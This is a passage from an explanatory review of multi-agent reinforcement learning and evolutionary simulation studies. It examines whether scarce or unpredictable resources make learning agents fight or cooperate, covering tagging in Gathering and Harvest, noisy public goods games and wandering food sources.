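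It also means that greater capability doesn't have a fixed effect on aggression. Results from recent work with language models are also mixed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) finds that models trained to reason cooperate less in games where players contribute to a shared fund. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compares 25 models, finds that the best predictor of cooperation is which company made the model. Cooperation rates in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

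Scarcity can also determine whether sophistication helps a group of agents. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven small language models repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. Groups of varied, adapting agents overloaded the resource more often than the simplest agents did when it had room for fewer than about half of the group, and less often when it had more room. The harm here is crowding, not attack. The simplest agents also had a built-in advantage, because each tried to use the resource with a probability equal to the share of agents the resource could hold, so their average demand matched its capacity from the start.

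### What the fixed timer leaves untested

An apple in Gathering always returns after the same number of steps, so the experiment varied the average supply but never made it random. However, lengthening the respawn time changes more than the average. The table shows what happens at one apple site if an agent picks each apple as soon as it appears.

| Respawn time | Average apples per step | Variance | Typical error in guessing when the apple returns |
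|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.9 steps |
| 100 steps | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 28.9 steps |

An agent that remembered when it picked the apple could predict its return exactly. But these networks have no memory, so an agent looking at an empty site can't tell whether the apple has just gone or is about to come back. If the agent is equally likely to see the site at any point in the cycle, its best guess will typically be wrong by the number of steps in the last column.

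In this experiment, scarcer apples meant lower variance but more uncertainty about timing. Aggression rose as variance fell, which shows that agents can learn to fight without large swings in supply. Uncertainty could still have contributed to the effect of scarcity. Showing the agents a countdown at each empty site would remove the uncertainty without changing the supply, and random respawn times with the same average would increase the uncertainty.

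### Later versions of the game

No published study using Gathering appears to have made that comparison. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) fixes the respawn time at 40 steps and the removal time at 20. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, uses 25 steps for both, with ten agents instead of two. In that study, a language model writes a program that controls the agents, then revises it three times using feedback on its performance.

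Some of Gallego's programs contained elaborate combat routines, while others divided the map into territories and never attacked. The peaceful programs came from models that were given measures such as equality between agents as well as the average reward. The extra information hardly changed the harvest, which for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4.59 apples a step with it and 4.58 without. All ten agents ran the same program, and the model was instructed to maximise their average reward. This removed the incentive to benefit one agent at another's expense, which had led the 2017 agents to fight.

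Other papers use the name "Gathering" for different games, which can mislead anyone looking for replications. The "gathering" in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) has no tagging. In *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), apples in "Gathering" grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. That rule matches the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), where apples return at random, with odds that depend on how many the agents leave.

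Random respawn is common in current test suites. In *SocialJax* (2025), for example, a coin appears on each empty tile with a probability of 0.0005 per step, and ores also appear randomly at set rates. To measure what this randomness adds to aggression, researchers would also need to run a version with a fixed timer and the same average respawn rate.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) varies hidden rules, including how quickly apples of different colours and ripeness grow back. The rules change between episodes but stay the same for all five trials within an episode, so the agents, which are prompted language models, are uncertain about stable rules. In the harvesting game, every team eventually used up the apples.

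Sudden shocks to supply more closely resemble the Embers' disasters. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) trained agents in a small commons and tested them with a sudden loss of apples and a period of slower regrowth. In a larger version with four agents and one sudden loss, agents rewarded only for eating finished the last apple in 25 of 50 episodes, compared with 6 of 50 for agents whose rewards also reflected the state of the commons. Both groups faced the same shock, so the difference shows the effect of the rewards. The researchers measured overuse rather than attacks.

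## Commons harvest, where fighting spread beyond shortage

In Gathering, apples grew back on a timer whatever the agents did. Several of the same DeepMind researchers also built a game in which the supply depends on how many apples the agents leave. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) introduced this game, and later versions are usually called Harvest. The agents first fought over the last few apples and later fought even when apples were plentiful, yet the group collected more food as the fighting spread.

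### Apples that need neighbours

Twelve agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple. At each step, an empty site grows a new apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The last two columns follow from that probability, assuming the number of nearby apples stays the same.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait | Standard deviation of the wait |
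|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows | – |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 99.5 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps | 19.5 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps | 9.5 steps |

Apple regrowth is density-dependent. As apples thin out, the next one takes longer to appear and its timing becomes harder to predict, so scarcity and unpredictability increase together. If agents strip a patch, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

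Agents can fire a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit earns no reward, and the agents are independent Q-learners with small networks and no memory. Perolat and colleagues did not test supply variance. They kept the regrowth rule fixed throughout and changed who could fire, where the walls stood and, on one map, how tightly the apples were packed.

### Four measures of a group

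An agent can become better at picking apples while the whole group collects fewer. The researchers therefore tracked four measures of each episode:

- Efficiency is the total number of apples collected, divided by the number of steps.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents collect the same amount, and 0.75 if two agents collect 150 and 50.
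- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and an early rush scores less.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play. To calculate it, multiply the number of agents by the number of steps, subtract all the steps that agents spend removed, and divide by the number of steps.

For example, 12 agents have 12,000 agent-steps in a 1,000-step episode. If 120 hits each remove an agent for 25 steps, 9,000 agent-steps remain, and dividing by the episode length gives a peace value of 9.

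The peace measure depends on successful hits, whereas the measure in Gathering counted shots, and the numbers of shots and hits can differ widely. In the largest evolutionary simulations by Bejjani and colleagues, agents without vision attacked on 6.5 percent of steps and killed 0.24 agents per attack. Agents with vision attacked on 1.5 percent of steps but killed 0.73 per attack. The blind agents attacked more than four times as often but killed only about 1.4 times as many agents.

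### Harvest, collapse and recovery

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents harvest peacefully. They start by acting at random and pick apples only by chance, so they don't deplete the stock. The total harvest is already close to its peak. The agents find no benefit in using the beam and soon learn not to, so peace rises.

From about episode 900, the agents are skilled enough to deplete their own supply. Each agent heads for the densest apples and picks as fast as it can, which leaves the patches no time to recover. At the worst point, the apples are gone about 500 steps into an episode, and the agents collect less than half as many as they did when acting at random.

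The recovery begins at about episode 1,500. Agents discover that when very few apples are left, they can tag a rival and take the apples it would have eaten. As training continues, they start tagging each other at higher and higher levels of abundance. Peace falls steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climb to slightly above their original levels. Fighting and food increase together, as deaths and rainfall did in Marsabit, but in Harvest the fighting helped to produce the food.

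### Why fighting raised the harvest

A tagged agent eats nothing for 25 steps, so frequent tagging has the same effect as a smaller population. A hypothetical patch of ten sites, all neighbours of one another, regrows fastest when it holds five apples. Each of the five empty sites then has a 0.1 chance of growing an apple at each step, for an average of 0.5 apples a step. If six agents each pick an apple every ten steps, they take 0.6 a step, which is more than that maximum. If regrowth always matched its average rate, they would strip the patch in about 36 steps and collect about 21 apples.

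Now suppose tagging keeps three of the six agents out of play at any time. The other three together take 0.3 apples a step, the patch settles at seven apples, and the group collects about 300 in an episode. Each agent gets about 50 apples instead of three or four, even though it spends half its time out of play.

Regrowth in the real game is random, so a run of slow regrowth can let agents take the last apple from a patch that would have survived at the average rate. The patch then stays bare. Variance can therefore cause lasting scarcity here, even if regrowth is high enough on average.

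The agents still fought more than was good for the group. After 3,000 episodes, Perolat and colleagues mixed policies that tag with policies that don't, in different proportions. An agent earned more by tagging, whatever the others did, but the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag.

When the researchers trained agents again with tagging disabled, the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended, and sustainability finished considerably lower. This supports their explanation that tagging protected the stock, since without it the agents did not learn enough restraint to make the apples last.

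### One armed agent and different walls

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest almost optimally, because it suffered all the losses from taking too much. To test whether a weapon could create the same incentive in a group, the researchers gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small part of the map, kept the others out and maintained a healthy stock of apples there. The other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map, and each collected fewer apples than the armed agent.

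The armed agent's behaviour resembles hoarding because it guarded apples it left unpicked. To test whether it guarded them to protect against a later shortage, an experimenter could make apples regrow no matter how few remained and see whether the agent still guarded them.

In another experiment all the agents could tag, but the maps differed. Three maps had the same arrangement of apples, in regions with one entrance, several entrances or no walls. The easier it was to keep others out, the more unequal the harvests became. With one entrance per region, the first agent to learn to defend its territory did much better than the others for a long time, but its advantage eventually faded. With several entrances or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage. On a fourth map, where one region had denser apples that regrew faster, the other agents never caught up with the first to learn.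 Layout can therefore affect how evenly food is divided even when the regrowth rule stays the same. These comparisons measured equality, so they don't show whether walls led to more tagging.

### Expected shortage or better fighters

The spread of tagging resembles what Ember and Ember describe, where people fight in good years as insurance against the bad ones they expect. The learning rule could produce this without any fear or explicit plan. Tagging first increases an agent's reward when agents compete for the last apples. As in Gathering, training then passes some of that value back to earlier situations, when apples are still plentiful, so an agent could learn to attack before the shortage arrives.

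But the agents caused the shortage themselves, and once they were skilled it came in episode after episode. Each episode started with a full stock, and the agents could see apples and rivals around them. The collapse had therefore become more like a yearly hungry season than an unpredictable disaster such as a drought. The Embers found that chronic scarcity, including hungry seasons, did not predict war. If the agents were fighting ahead of shortage, they were probably responding to one that experience had made largely predictable. Some uncertainty remained, because regrowth was random and agents without memory couldn't tell how much of the episode was left.

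The agents may have learned to tag for an immediate advantage rather than in anticipation of shortage. Early in training, they were poor shots and their rivals harvested slowly. Later, each tag took less time and removed a faster harvester, so tagging could be worthwhile in a full patch even if no shortage was coming. A tag also lasts only 25 steps, so it does little to protect an agent against a shortage hundreds of steps away unless the agent keeps tagging.

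An experimenter could separate these explanations by training agents with the same density of apples but regrowth that doesn't depend on how many they leave. If tagging still spread to full patches, expected depletion wouldn't be needed to explain it. The 2017 results show that fighting can spread beyond present shortage, but they are weak evidence that unpredictability makes it spread.

### Recoveries with less fighting, or none

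Later experiments with the same kind of regrowth often reproduce the collapse but not the recovery. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten independent Q-learners that could remove one another with a beam. Their average return peaked near 67 apples early in training, then fell to about 50, and sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260. Training continued beyond 5,000 episodes, well past the point where the 2017 agents began to recover. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also found that ordinary learners peaked and then settled well below that level. Agents with preferences for altruism and fairness improved slowly throughout training and finished near the ordinary learners' peak.

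Groups can also do well with less fighting. In a second version of the experiment, Wu gave each agent a reputation and added it to the agent's reward. An agent lost reputation if others saw it take one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent in good standing. Average returns rose above 110, and the agents were more peaceful than those without reputations. However, the agents were rewarded directly for restraint, so they did not have to discover its later benefits for themselves.

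*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) used imitation instead. Some agents learned to match how sustainably others harvested, which gave the others a reason to be less selfish. The group began to overharvest early in training and then recovered.

Defensible territories do not guarantee a recovery either. *SocialJax* includes an open version of Harvest and one with rooms, each with a single entrance that an agent can defend with a beam. Agents rewarded only for their own apples had returns of 67 in the open version and 71 in the version with rooms. When all agents received a common reward, the returns were 420 and 338. In the suite's main training runs, all agents share one network, which may prevent any single agent from learning to hold a room before the others do.

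Expecting a shortage can also make agents eat faster instead of attacking. Guo and colleagues gave prompted language models a beam that removed a rival for 12 steps. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents at first made the apples last much longer by waiting for regrowth. From the third trial on, almost all of these agents concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile, because others would strip the patches anyway. In a team of different models, one Claude agent tried the beam on the worst offender, but noted that "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it."

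### Evolving populations that deplete their food

The collapse also occurs in populations that evolve instead of learning from rewards. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, simulated up to 1,000 agents on a grid of 80,000 squares for a million steps, without resetting the food or the population. Agents reproduce if they keep their energy high enough for long enough, and their offspring inherit slightly altered networks. Food spreads to neighbouring squares, faster in some regions than others, and very occasionally appears on its own. The agents can't attack, so the simulation can show greed but not aggression.

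Food and population grew so fast that three of the five runs collapsed. In one surviving run, the agents ate most of the food, and the numbers of agents and food items then rose and fell in cycles, as predator and prey populations do. From about step 200,000, some agents stayed beside patches and let the food spread, while others travelled and ate whatever they found. In the other surviving run, agents kept the map almost bare of food, and nearly all of them travelled.

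Hamon and colleagues then tested 50 evolved agents, one at a time, in small worlds with different amounts of food and no regrowth. Nine were significantly more likely to eat the food they saw when it was scarce. At the study's 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce two or three such agents. But an agent's energy has an upper limit, so it may lose little by leaving food uneaten when food is plentiful. In another test, where reproduction added new agents, the agents ate more at first, then slowed down and spread out.

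Agents can create a shortage without eating too much. On a simulated beach studied by Bejjani and colleagues, agents needed biomass to reproduce but had to return to the sea for water. Those without a compass often wandered inland and died, leaving their biomass where the others couldn't safely reach it. In one run, the last agent died around step 185,000, although the total biomass had never changed.

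## Learners that are unsure of payoffs or conditions

In Gathering and Harvest, scarcer apples were also harder to predict, so those games can't separate the effect of scarcity from that of unpredictability. Two other studies changed how much the agents knew without changing the environment. Their agents can't attack one another, but they can do harm by either defecting, which means keeping their resources out of a joint project, or overusing a stock. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, found that uncertainty made learners much less cooperative, while Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, found that enough uncertainty could make them more cooperative.

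### A game with an uncertain multiplier

Orzan and colleagues used a public goods game in which two players each have 4 coins and either contribute all of them or keep them all. The game multiplies the contributed coins by a number f and splits the result equally between the players, regardless of who contributed.

| Multiplier f | Both contribute | Only one contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
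| 0.5 | 2 each | Contributor 1, other 5 | 4 each |
| 1.0 | 4 each | Contributor 2, other 6 | 4 each |
| 1.5 | 6 each | Contributor 3, other 7 | 4 each |
| 3.5 | 14 each | Contributor 7, other 11 | 4 each |

A contributor gives up 4 coins and gets back half of 4f, so contributing changes its payoff by 2f − 4 coins, whatever the other player does. If f is above 2, contributing is best for both the player and the pair. If f is below 1, contributing reduces the pair's total. Between 1 and 2, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because contributing increases the pair's total but reduces the contributor's payoff.

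The researchers trained a pool of ten deep Q-networks. They repeatedly picked two agents and a multiplier between 0.5 and 3.5 at random, then had the pair play 200 rounds. In the basic version, an agent saw only the multiplier and had no record of its partner's moves. Some agents saw the exact multiplier, while others saw it with a random error whose standard deviation was 2, which is large for a range only 3 wide. The multipliers had the same average and variance in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of unpredictability. However, the agents were unsure of the return on cooperation, not the supply of a resource.

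The table shows how often agents contributed at the end of training. The last column is a calculated benchmark for an agent that gets noisy readings, maximizes only its own coins, and contributes whenever its reading is above 2. A cut-off of 2 is best because the multipliers are spread evenly around it.

| Multiplier | Exact reading | Noisy reading | Benchmark for a noisy reading |
|---|---|---|---|
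| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 77% |

At a multiplier of 3.5, misreadings alone would have lowered the contribution rate to 77 percent, but the agents contributed only 40 percent of the time. They were also too cautious, and they earned fewer coins as a result.

The fall from 78 to 16 percent at 1.5 is harder to interpret, because a self-interested agent with an exact reading should never contribute there. Orzan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the high starting point. Deep Q-learning doesn't always settle on the self-interested choice. The agents may also have carried over a habit of contributing from games with higher multipliers, because the part of the training range where contributing is best for everyone (2 to 3.5) was three times as wide as the part where it destroys coins (0.5 to 1). Simpler learners, which stored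 a separate value for each of four multipliers, did learn to defect at 1.5. Part of the fall may therefore have come from agents no longer making a mistake that had helped the group.

An earlier experiment, *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023), supports this interpretation. It used a different learning algorithm and a smaller error, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise raised the contribution rate from 2 to 20 percent in the dilemma at 1.5, and lowered it from 100 to 76 percent at 2.5. An agent that contributes whenever its reading is above 2 would do so 16 percent of the time at 1.5 and 84 percent at 2.5, so misreadings explain most of both changes. An agent that can't tell the games apart treats them more alike, and whether cooperation in the dilemma then rises or falls depends on how high it was without noise.

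### Reputations, steering agents and imagined partners

Orzan and colleagues then tested three aids to cooperation. The first was reputation, which was either good or bad and visible to the partner. An agent earned a good reputation by contributing when its partner had a good reputation or by not contributing when its partner had a bad one. Otherwise, it got a bad reputation. Reputations did not change when the true multiplier was below 1.

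The researchers also replaced some learners with "steering agents", which follow a fixed rule. A steering agent contributes if its partner has a good reputation and its own noisy reading is at least 1.

The third aid was an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself. Nine tenths of its reward came from an imagined game against a copy of itself, with the multiplier f set to its noisy reading. If both copies contribute, each gets 4f coins, compared with 4 if neither does, so contributing looks worthwhile once the reading passes 1 instead of 2.

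All the figures below are for agents with noisy readings.

| Multiplier | No aid | Reputation | Intrinsic reward | Both | Both, with half the pool steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 22% | 31% | 30% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 25% | 36% | 37% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 33% | 45% | 49% | 71% |
| 3.5 | 40% | 65% | 78% | 83% | 91% |

The aids still worked under uncertainty, but partly by making agents contribute more in every game, including the one where contributions destroy coins. This was clearest with steering agents that lacked the intrinsic reward. When they made up 90 percent of the pool, contributions reached 98 percent at multipliers of both 1.5 and 1.0, though the pair gains nothing at 1.0, and 45 percent at 0.5.

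The combination in the last column separated the best game from the worst more sharply than the benchmark did, which no agent could do from its own reading alone. The reputations may have supplied the missing information, because the rule that assigned them used the true multiplier. A real group would need someone who knew the true multiplier to run such a system.

### When only one player is uncertain

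The 2023 experiment also paired an agent that saw the exact multiplier with one whose readings had an error of 2. The informed agent contributed when doing so raised its own payoff and almost never otherwise. At a multiplier of 1.5, the uncertain agent contributed 36 percent of the time and the informed agent 1 percent.

When the researchers let the informed agent send messages, the uncertain agent contributed at least 95 percent of the time in every game. The informed agent still mostly kept its coins at 0.5 and 1.5. The reported rates imply these average payoffs in coins:

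| Multiplier | Informed, no messages | Informed, with messages | Uncertain, no messages | Uncertain, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 2.5 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| 3.5 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 13.2 |

The uncertain agent did slightly or much worse with messages in all four games, so it should have learned to ignore them. It may have kept responding to them because training included an extra term that encouraged agents to let messages influence their actions. Without that term, deception might have been less successful. A statistical model of past readings also offered some protection, since an uncertain agent with such a model contributed 47 percent of the time at 0.5, compared with 95 percent without it.

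Messages were more useful when both agents were uncertain. At 1.5, messages raised contributions from 20 to 54 percent, or to 65 percent if the agents also modelled their readings. Fully informed pairs that could exchange messages reached only 32 percent. However, the error was 0.5 when both agents were uncertain and 2 when only one was, so the difference might partly come from the amount of noise. *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), a journal follow-up, also reports that communication helps groups with equal uncertainty, but that informed agents use it to exploit uncertain ones.

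### Coarse views of a growing stock

In an ordinary simulation, an agent's behaviour depends partly on which experiences it happens to have. Barfuss and Mann removed this luck by using equations in which each update reflects the average of everything that could happen under the current policies. If X(o, a) is the probability that an agent takes action a after observation o, each update multiplies it by

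exp[αβδ(o, a)]

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here δ measures how much better or worse the action does than the agent's current estimate, α is the learning rate, and β sets how strongly the agent favours the actions it rates highest. The agent treats its observation as the true state of the world. If several states look the same to it, the equations average over them, giving more weight to those that occur more often.

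One of Barfuss and Mann's models has a single agent that harvests a renewable stock, such as fish. The stock s grows each step by 0.8s(1 − s/C), where C is the largest stock the environment can support. With C = 8, growth peaks at 1.6 units, when the stock is 4. The agent can take nothing, a small harvest of about 1.3 units or a large one of about 1.9, so repeated large harvests take more than even the fastest growth can replace. Its reward is the size of the harvest, reduced by nine tenths if the stock is empty before or after that step. Growth also has some randomness, which they kept the same throughout.

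They compared an agent that saw the exact stock level with agents that could not tell some neighbouring levels apart. Most of the coarser views made learning about 10 percent faster but lowered the final reward. A few views of intermediate detail sped up learning and also raised the reward by about 1 percent. That gain is small, but in the models with seven to nine stock levels, the best possible policy earned only 1.3 to 2.4 percent more than the fully informed learner.

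The learner could gain from worse information because it was maximising discounted rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9, while Barfuss and Mann judged it by its average reward, which weights future rewards as much as present ones. A perfectly rational agent judged by the rewards it maximises can never gain this way. The helpful views made the learner act as if it were more patient. A designer might get the same benefit by raising the discount factor, which would be easier than finding the right view. There are 256 ways to divide nine stock levels into groups of neighbours, and Barfuss and Mann found no obvious rule that identifies the good ones.

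The model has no rival, so it shows only that a learner with a blurred view of a resource does not necessarily overuse it.

### Uncertainty that removes the temptation

In the other relevant model, two agents play either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt each round, with equal probability. In a Stag Hunt, each agent does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect. Each agent's observation of which game it is playing is wrong with probability ν.

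Invented payoffs show how noise can help. In both games, suppose that mutual cooperation gives each agent 5, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone cooperator gets −1. A lone defector gets 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma but only 2 in the Stag Hunt. Now take an agent that sees a Prisoner's Dilemma and has a partner that always cooperates. Defecting gains it 1 if the observation is right and costs it 3 if the observation is wrong, so its expected gain is

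(1 − ν) − 3ν = 1 − 4ν

If the observation is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the agent should defect. Above that error rate, it does better to cooperate whatever it sees. The same is true of its partner, so mutual cooperation becomes stable.

Barfuss and Mann's learners always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they observed perfectly which game they were in. With a little observation noise, they also defected in Stag Hunts that they mistook for Prisoner's Dilemmas. Above a critical noise level, cooperation in both games became a stable outcome. Mutual defection remained stable too, so the outcome depended on the agents' initial policies. Learning became very slow near the critical level, so an experimenter who stopped training early could miss the change.

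When only one agent's view was noisy, that agent eventually cooperated in both games, while the informed agent kept defecting in every Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs above, an agent that can't distinguish the games at all averages 2 against the informed agent if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. The informed agent then averages 5.5, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. An agent that could choose its own level of information would benefit from being the informed one, so Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority might have to keep agents equally uncertain.

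Randomness in agents' choices (exploration) can also support cooperation, even when the agents observe their environment without error. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose environment responds to their behaviour. A moderate amount of exploration could lead them to cooperate whatever their initial policies. Experiments on noisy observation therefore need to hold exploration constant, as Barfuss and Mann did in their dilemma.

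### What the agents were unsure about

The two main studies differ less than their headline results suggest. In both, agents were unsure of the payoffs, and a risk-neutral learner that can't tell which game it is playing should respond to the average payoffs. The average of Barfuss and Mann's two games rewards cooperation with a cooperative partner. In the public goods game, the average multiplier is 2. At that multiplier, contributing neither gains nor loses a player anything, so an agent that knows nothing about the current multiplier has no reason to prefer either choice. If the multipliers ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 instead, the average would be 3, and this uncertainty should encourage agents to contribute even when the actual multiplier is 1.5.

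Experiments with people suggest another difference between Orzan and colleagues' study and Barfuss and Mann's. Levati and Morone (2009), in *Voluntary contributions with risky and uncertain marginal returns*, found that uncertain returns didn't reduce cooperation if contributing still benefited the group in the worst case. Orzan and colleagues' worst case was a multiplier of 0.5, which destroys half of what the players contribute, while in Barfuss and Mann's model cooperation benefits the pair in both games. But worst cases shouldn't matter to a risk-neutral learner. Attitudes to risk can also matter in evolutionary models, and *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (2026) reports that uncertain payoffs can promote cooperation when combined with risk preferences.

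Players who share a resource may also know the payoffs in every state but not which state the resource is in. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) compared evolving populations in which everyone knew whether conditions were rich or poor with populations in which no one knew. The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in both rich and poor conditions, so averaging the payoffs couldn't remove the temptation to defect.

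In one of their games, a defection in rich conditions made conditions poor for one round. Informed populations learned to cooperate, while ignorant ones mostly defected because they couldn't adapt their responses to the conditions. In a slightly different game, where poor conditions lasted until at least one player cooperated, ignorant populations cooperated more than informed ones. Of the 64 games in which conditions depended only on the players' choices and not on chance, just two could produce a sizeable benefit from ignorance.

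### Doubts about the partner

Agents may know the payoffs and the state of the resource but still be unsure of each other's intentions. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each intended move had a fixed chance of being switched to its opposite. Their agents knew the error rate and tried to work out whether a defection was deliberate. This helped when errors were rare, but as the error rate rose from 10 to 15 percent, mutual cooperation between two such agents collapsed to 25 percent of rounds. If both had always intended to cooperate, errors alone would have left mutual cooperation at 72 percent.

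The agents could still distinguish accidents from hostility. They planned five rounds ahead, and whether they cooperated depended on how likely they thought a partner was to remain friendly for that long. At an error rate of 10 percent, they had learned that a cooperative partner would stay cooperative for another round with probability 0.907, or 0.61 over five rounds. At 15 percent, the figures were 0.761 and 0.26. Because the agents now thought lasting cooperation was unlikely, each retaliated, which gave the other more evidence of hostility. Cooperation did not collapse in this way when the partner used tit-for-tat, a fixed rule that copies the other player's last move.

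The agents were all uncertain here, as in Barfuss and Mann's dilemma, but the uncertainty had the opposite effect. An agent that acts on its suspicions can make its partner hostile, while its beliefs about a multiplier don't change the multiplier. The Embers described a similar danger in mistrust between neighbours.

An unstable supply could create doubts of this kind. Suppose two agents have agreed to share food, and each can see only its own patch. If both patches always deliver 10 units, a partner that gives nothing when asked has broken its promise. If each patch instead delivers either 20 units or none, with equal probability, an honest partner has nothing to give half the time, and a dishonest one can falsely claim to have nothing. Random shortages could then lead to retaliation even between agents that both meant to share. An experimenter could test this by keeping the supply the same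 and letting some pairs see each other's patches. If those pairs fought less, the conflict in the other pairs would come partly from doubts about the partner.

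## Evolving populations whose food moves at random

Orzan and colleagues and Barfuss and Mann varied what their learners knew. Evolutionary simulations, in which strategies spread because successful agents have more offspring or imitators, more often vary the supply itself. In most of them, an unstable supply favours cooperation, contrary to what the Embers' findings on war would suggest.

### Food sources that wander

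In *Evolution of cooperation among migrating resource-oriented agents under environmental variability*, Inaba and Akiyama (2025) asked whether Africa's unstable climate in the Middle Stone Age could have made early humans more cooperative. In the main version of their model, 1,000 agents live on a grid of 400 by 200 cells with edges that wrap around. Each cell holds at most one agent. At each step, each of the two food sources moves to a random neighbouring cell with a fixed probability. Inaba and Akiyama tested probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

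The agents don't eat the food. Each cell has a threshold between 0 and 1, which is lowest near the sources, and an agent is secure if its score reaches the threshold of its cell. Every agent either always cooperates or always defects, and it plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with each agent in the eight cells around it. In the main runs, mutual cooperation pays each agent 1 and mutual defection pays 0, while a lone defector gets 1.2 and a lone cooperator gets −0.2. If an agent's payoffs add up to π, its score is

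1/(1 + e^(4 − π))

| Agent | Total payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent with no neighbours, or a defector among defectors | 0 | 0.02 |
| Cooperator with 4 cooperating neighbours | 4 | 0.50 |
| Defector with 4 cooperating neighbours | 4.8 | 0.69 |
| Cooperator with 8 cooperating neighbours | 8 | 0.98 |

An agent that falls short of its threshold copies its highest-scoring neighbour, with a 1 percent chance of adopting the opposite strategy instead. It may also move to a neighbouring cell, and the probability that it does so is the measure of mobility. One move in ten is towards food and the rest are random. An agent that reaches its threshold stays where it is and keeps its strategy.

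### A little movement was enough

The population started with no cooperators. Inaba and Akiyama ran each combination of settings 100 times for 10,000 generations and averaged the share of cooperators over the second half of each run. When mobility was above about 0.2, moving the food with a probability of 0.1 per step raised cooperation, and moving it more often did not raise it further. At lower mobility, cooperation did not evolve, because the food moved away before groups of cooperators could form around it.

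In one run, the food stayed still for 2,000 generations, moved for the next 2,000, and so on. Cooperation had already risen to just under 50 percent and levelled off before the food first moved, and it rose sharply once the food began to move.

Inaba and Akiyama attribute the rise in cooperation to moving food, which breaks up blocks of defectors on rich sites. Near stationary food, defectors reach their thresholds without help, so they neither move nor change strategy, and they form large blocks that keep other agents out. When the food moves, agents at the edge of a block fall below their thresholds and have to move or copy a neighbour. The block breaks up, and small groups of cooperators replace it, because agents that help one another can live on poorer cells.

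The effect depends on having a large block to break up. It was weaker with one food source, and starting half or all of the agents as cooperators masked it. Moving food therefore seems to help a population escape defection more than it helps established cooperators.

In populations of fewer than about 2,000 agents that rarely moved, there was more cooperation when the food stayed still. In larger populations, cooperators met often enough to form groups even when the food moved. Cooperation rose by about 20 to 40 percent when agents headed for food on one move in ten instead of always moving at random. But heading for food on more than two moves in ten reduced it, because agents got in each other's way.

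### Moving the food also changed how much there was

The model doesn't cleanly separate variance from scarcity. A single moving source shifts the pattern of thresholds without changing their average. With two sources, the average depends on how far apart they are. A rough calculation from the model's formula gives an average threshold of 0.53 when the sources are in the same place and 0.30 when they are half the grid apart, as in the arrangement Inaba and Akiyama illustrate. When the sources move away from the illustrated arrangement, the average cell usually becomes poorer.

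The area where defectors can live without help changes even more. With two sources half the grid apart, about 9,500 of the 80,000 cells have thresholds low enough for a defector to live among other defectors. Most of these cells lie along the line between the sources, which runs all the way round the grid. If the sources drift just two cells closer together along that line, the longer way round becomes too poor, and about half of this area is lost. The single-source version, which has a smaller grid, has only about 21 such cells. That could explain why it had only small groups of defectors, and it suggests that part of the main result comes from losing these cells. Moving the two sources while keeping the distance between them fixed would show how much effect movement has on its own.

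### Local shifts and general shortages

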